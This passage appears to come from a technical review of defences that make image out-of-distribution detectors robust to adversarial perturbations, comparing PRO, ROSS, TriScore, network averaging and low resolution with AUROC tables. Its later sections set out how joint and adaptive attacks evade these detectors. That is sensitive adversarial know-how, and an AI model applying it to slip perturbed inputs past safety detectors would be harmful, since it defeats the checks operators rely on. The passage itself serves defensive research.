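|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | None | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| Mahalanobis | 1/255 | 0.561 | 0.549 | 0.687 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | None | 0.969 | 0.971 | 0.977 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 1/255 | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.786 |

Fort lists the drop for the relative score's average as 9.05 points, but the two AUROCs are 19.05 points apart.

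Averaging helps because a pixel change that fools one network may do little to the other. If the slopes of the two scores had similar sizes but were otherwise unrelated, they would partly cancel at some pixels, and a sign step would move the average about 29% less than it would move either score alone. The bell-curve conversion gives a smaller reduction, between 11% and 16%, so the two networks probably share many of their weak directions. This is plausible for similar networks fine-tuned on the same images.

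Even this modest gain may be overestimated. Fort's attack had no projection, which weakens it when gradient signs change during the attack. The sum of two networks' gradients may change sign more often than either gradient alone. He perturbed only the outliers and gives exact figures only for perturbations of 1/255. The method also runs two networks on each image, so an engineer with only one has to train or find a second.

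### Shrinking the picture

Fort's other remedy is low-resolution input. His Mahalanobis detector lost little performance when he perturbed the original 32 × 32 file instead of the enlarged image. He computed the gradient through the enlargement, so the attack accounted for this step.

A defender could try to get the same benefit by shrinking every incoming picture to 32 × 32 before enlarging it. If each small pixel is the average of a block of large ones, it can't change by more than the budget, however the attacker uses the extra pixels. Fort's pictures were small to begin with, so shrinking them would lose no detail. But shrinking ordinary photographs would remove much of what the classifier uses, and Fort did not test that.

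Low resolution alone does not protect a detector. Chen and colleagues' attack at 1/255 defeated MSP on 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 images, although it was harsher than Fort's because it perturbed both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

### PRO: searching for the lowest score

*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduced PRO, short for "perturbation rectified OOD detection". PRO makes a small adversarial change to every input, taking up to seven gradient steps to lower the image's score, and uses the resulting score in place of the original. The method assumes that the scores of familiar images fall less than those of outliers.

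There is a partial argument for the bet when the classifier is adversarially trained. That training sets a lower bound on the MSP of familiar images. The bound also limits the entropy of their outputs because, for a given top probability, entropy is highest when the other classes share the rest equally. With ten classes and a worst-case loss of 0.1, the top probability is at least 0.905 and the entropy is at most 0.52, compared with a maximum of 2.30. Outliers have no such limit, so their scores can fall further.

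On networks without adversarial training, this assumption has to be tested by experiment. On a CIFAR-10 network, a single step lowered MSP more for outliers than for familiar images. On ImageNet networks, MSP hardly changed for many familiar images but fell considerably for a notable share of them.

PRO's assumption seems to contradict ODIN, which relies on familiar images having larger slopes than outliers. The temperature probably explains the difference. The softmax score of a typical familiar image is saturated, so a tiny step hardly changes it, while ODIN's high temperature removes the saturation. If this is right, PRO partly measures how saturated the softmax output is.

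The gains on unperturbed images are small and depend on the backbone:

- On five CIFAR-100 networks, applying PRO to temperature-scaled MSP changed the average AUROC by between −0.5 and +3.1 points.
- On three CIFAR-10 networks built to be robust, applying it to plain MSP changed the AUROC by between −0.5 and +0.2 points.
- On four ImageNet networks, applying it to plain MSP added 0.5 to 0.9 points for near outliers and changed the result for far outliers by between −0.1 and +1.5 points.

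The effect also varies between outlier sets. On one of the CIFAR-100 networks, PRO with the entropy score raised the AUROC from 0.833 to 0.896 for house numbers but lowered it from 0.705 to 0.685 for handwritten digits. The step size and number of steps were tuned on the benchmark's evaluation set, and the best values can differ between networks.

Stoica and colleagues tested PRO against an attack that used the gradient of PRO's starting score but did not account for PRO's search. PRO raised the AUROC considerably when the attack perturbed familiar images, but much less when it perturbed outliers. With GEN on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the AUROC rose from 0.260 to 0.560 for perturbed familiar images and from 0.035 to 0.105 for perturbed outliers. On CIFAR-100, PRO sometimes slightly lowered the AUROC for perturbed outliers.

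This is partly because PRO's search is too short to undo a perturbation of eight brightness levels. Its published settings for MSP on CIFAR-10 are three steps of 0.0003 each on normalised pixel values, which total less than a tenth of a level.

In an inlier attack, the attacker lowers a familiar image's score, and PRO then lowers it further, as if the attacker had a slightly larger perturbation budget. Any benefit must come from PRO lowering outliers' scores more than those of familiar images.

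An attacker who knows about the search would look for an outlier whose whole neighbourhood scores as familiar. One simple way is to run PRO's search at every attack step, compute the gradient at the point where the search ends, and apply that gradient to the image. Neither Stoica and colleagues nor Gursoy and Mansard, who tested PRO with classifier attacks, tried this.

### Smoothing the score with random noise

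Stoica and colleagues propose a detector called ROSS, which replaces PRO's directed search with random noise. It works in four steps:

1. Make 25 copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each.
2. Compute an ordinary score, such as MSP, energy, GEN or fDBD, for every copy. Higher values mean more familiar.
3. Take the median of the 25 scores, M, and the typical distance of the scores from it, D. (D is the median of the 25 distances.)
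4. Combine them with S₉₅, the value that 95% of held-out familiar images exceed:

S = min(S₉₅, M) + max(0, M − S₉₅) · (1 + λ/D), with λ = 0.05

The last factor is a bonus for stability. Suppose S₉₅ is 0.70 and two images both have a median of 0.90. The image with D = 0.01 scores 0.70 + 0.20 × 6 = 1.90, and the image with D = 0.10 scores 0.70 + 0.20 × 1.5 = 1.00. An image with a median of 0.60 gets no bonus, so its score stays 0.60.

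By the formula, S is above S₉₅ exactly when M is. With the threshold set at S₉₅, to accept 95% of familiar images, ROSS therefore makes the same decisions as the median alone. The bonus can only reorder the accepted images, so it can raise the AUROC without changing any decision at that threshold.

The bonus is used because outliers should have less stable scores than familiar images. This was true on CIFAR-10 with GEN, where D alone had an average AUROC of 0.705. But on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, D had AUROCs of 0.344 and 0.384, so outliers usually had more stable scores than familiar images. On those two datasets, ROSS and the plain median had practically the same AUROC on untouched images.

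The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 under 40-step attacks, with perturbed familiar images first and perturbed outliers second.

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 0.720 / 0.569 | 0.524 / 0.241 | 0.260 / 0.035 |
| PRO with GEN | 0.818 / 0.730 | 0.719 / 0.413 | 0.560 / 0.105 |
| ROSS with GEN | 0.788 / 0.788 | 0.720 / 0.716 | 0.569 / 0.543 |
| fDBD | 0.762 / 0.695 | 0.589 / 0.435 | 0.355 / 0.179 |
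| PRO with fDBD | 0.827 / 0.749 | 0.724 / 0.476 | 0.541 / 0.196 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 0.810 / 0.810 | 0.743 / 0.746 | 0.591 / 0.588 |

ROSS performs about equally well in both directions, and it does much better than PRO against perturbed outliers. On CIFAR-100, its figures were 0.61 to 0.65 at a budget of 2/255 and 0.38 to 0.45 at 8/255, where they were still well above those of the other scores.

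These attacks perturbed one group at a time. For ROSS with GEN, the bell-curve formula predicts a two-sided AUROC of about 0.72 at 2/255, 0.55 at 4/255 and 0.23 at 8/255.

Noise also makes detection worse on images that have not been attacked. With GEN on CIFAR-10, a noise level of 0.025 gave an AUROC of 0.912 without an attack and 0.189 against outliers perturbed by 8/255. At the chosen level of 0.1, the AUROCs were 0.847 and 0.543, and at 0.25 they were 0.588 and 0.505.

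Every figure in the table comes from an attack on the base score, computed at the image without noise. An attacker can also compute gradients through the network for each noisy copy, so the lack of gradients in ROSS's own calculation doesn't make it resistant to gradient attacks, contrary to what Stoica and colleagues argue. The noise moves a CIFAR image by a Euclidean distance of about 5.5, more than six times as far as the largest perturbation at 4/255, so the gradient at the image without noise may be a poor guide to the scores ROSS uses.

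The natural adaptive attack averages the gradient over many noisy copies at each step, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Stoica and colleagues tried it at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, against a version of ROSS with five copies instead of 25. It was weaker than the attack on the base score, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. They take this as support for their main test and cite earlier work that found little benefit from EOT at low noise levels.

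An attacker who knows about ROSS can always use the simpler attack instead, so if the adaptive attack does worse, it was probably poorly tuned. Gradients averaged over few copies are noisy, and Stoica and colleagues don't say how many copies they used per step. They also report that black-box attacks could not reliably lower ROSS's performance within 8/255, but they give no figures.

A mathematical guarantee exists for the median, but it is too weak to help here. If σ is the noise level and r is the Euclidean length of a perturbation, the true median must stay between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) quantiles of the scores for the untouched image's noisy copies. A perturbation of 2/255 on every value of a CIFAR image has r = 0.43, or about 4.3σ if the noise is on the same scale. The range between those quantiles then covers all but about 14 in a million of the scores.

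### TriScore: three scores and a gate

Gursoy and Mansard combine three scores from one network, reasoning that a perturbation is unlikely to leave all three looking normal. The first is the energy score, computed after subtracting each class's average logit. The other two measure how fragile the prediction is.

The fragility score uses a margin Δ, the gap between the top logit and the average of the next four. The detector computes g, the gradient of Δ with respect to the late features. To a first approximation, Δ/‖g‖ is how far the features would have to move to reduce Δ to zero. The score is −log(Δ²/‖g‖²), so a high value means a fragile prediction. The detector averages this score over the image, its mirror image and a slightly cropped version.

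The consistency score uses the same three views. It compares the class probabilities for the original with those for the flipped and the cropped versions, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

The detector expresses each score in standard deviations from its average on up to 5,000 held-out familiar images. A gate then gives the most weight to the score furthest above its threshold, which is the 90th percentile for energy and the 70th for the other two. The weight of score j is proportional to exp(rⱼ/0.6), where rⱼ is the amount by which the score exceeds its threshold.

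For example, suppose the standardised scores are 0.5 for energy, 3.5 for fragility and 0.6 for consistency, with cutoffs of 1.3, 0.5 and 0.5. The excesses are 0, 3.0 and 0.1, so fragility gets 98.5% of the weight. This one strong alarm is enough to raise the final score to 3.46, compared with 1.53 for a plain average.

The main test used ten attacks on the classifier, including PGD, DeepFool and AutoAttack. The attacks that cap the change to each pixel had a budget of 4/255. The test treats rejecting an attacked image as correct. For each network, the table gives the mean AUROC over the ten attacks, alongside that of the best of the 15 other post-hoc detectors.

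| Network | TriScore | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.621 | 0.604 (PRO) |
| RegNet | 0.720 | 0.711 (PRO) |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.631 | 0.620 (GEN) |
| Swin-T | 0.659 | 0.654 (GEN) |

TriScore ranks first on all four networks, and resampling the test images showed that its lead over GEN was unlikely to be due to chance. But the lead is less than two points, and TriScore is far from reliable. With a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images, it caught only 6.4% to 13.2% of the attacked ones.

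The 15 competitors don't include the Mahalanobis score or its relative version, the only two of 16 detectors that stood out on ImageNet under PGD in Lorenz and colleagues' benchmark. The two tests also seem to use PGD attacks of different strength. On a ResNet-50 at 4/255, the energy score's AUROC under PGD was 0.001 in Lorenz and colleagues' test and 0.494 in this one, while its AUROC under FGSM was similar in both (0.744 and 0.735).

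Part of TriScore's advantage comes from combining different detectors. A combination of GEN, the nearest-neighbour score and MSP averaged 0.668 over the four networks, slightly above TriScore's 0.658. However, the combination scored lower on the worst network (0.611 compared with 0.621), and it has to search features from all 1.28 million training images. On ordinary outliers, seven of the 15 detectors scored higher than TriScore.

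### The repairs side by side

The results in this table are AUROCs unless marked otherwise. Two figures separated by a slash are for perturbed familiar images and perturbed outliers.

| Repair | How it works | Attack | Cost per image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, with Mahalanobis | Mean score of two networks | On the average itself, 1/255, outliers only | Two networks instead of one | 0.687, up from 0.561 and 0.549 |
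| Low resolution, with Mahalanobis | Attacker can change only the small file | Through the enlargement, 1/255, outliers only | No extra passes | 0.931, up from 0.413 |
| PRO, with GEN | Lowest score found in a short search | On GEN, ignoring the search, 4/255 | Up to seven gradient steps | 0.719 / 0.413, up from 0.524 / 0.241 |
| ROSS, with GEN | Median over noisy copies, plus a bonus | On GEN, ignoring the noise, 4/255 | 25 forward passes | 0.720 / 0.716, up from 0.524 / 0.241 |
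| TriScore | Three scores and a gate | On the classifier, mostly 4/255 | Three forward and three partial backward passes | 0.62 to 0.72 for rejecting attacked images |
| TriScore | Same | On the classifier and TriScore together, 4/255 | Same | 86% to 99% of images misclassified and accepted |

Stoica and colleagues measured 11.4 milliseconds per CIFAR image for ROSS and 9.6 for plain MSP. The gap is small despite the extra passes because a graphics card can process ROSS's 25 copies of the image together. A server that already runs full batches would slow down much more. In Gursoy and Mansard's timing on a CIFAR-10 benchmark, TriScore took 65 seconds, PRO 69, MSP 26 and the nearest-neighbour score 380.

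### Why catching classifier attacks isn't enough

An attack designed to fool the classifier affects the detector's score only as a side effect. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for a perturbation that changes the predicted class but leaves the score normal.

Gursoy and Mansard's joint attack shows how little it takes to evade TriScore. The weight λ sets how much of the attack's effort goes into evasion. The table gives the share of 2,000 ImageNet images that were both misclassified and accepted, at a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images.

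| Network | λ = 0 (classifier only) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% |

With TriScore, Swin-T is the worst of the four at λ = 0.25, although it looks far safer than ResNet-50 at λ = 0.

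A rough calculation explains why a small λ is enough. The attack scales the gradients for its two goals to the same length and weights the detector's by λ. If the two gradients are independent and their entries are normally distributed, a sign step on the weighted sum changes the classification loss by 1/√(1 + λ²) as much as a step devoted to that loss, and the detector's score by λ/√(1 + λ²) as much as a step devoted to that score. At λ = 0.25, the attacker keeps 97% of the effect on the classifier and gets 24% of the possible effect on the detector. At λ = 2, only 45% of the effect on the classifier is left, which fits the sharp drop in the last column.

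Adding more scores helps little. An attacker who has to satisfy k unrelated objectives at once still gets about 1/√k of the full effect on each, or half for four. TriScore's three scores are also related, since they all depend on the same logits. Images perturbed to evade TriScore also got past MSP, the maximum logit, energy and GEN at least 99% of the time, although the attack had not targeted any of these scores separately.
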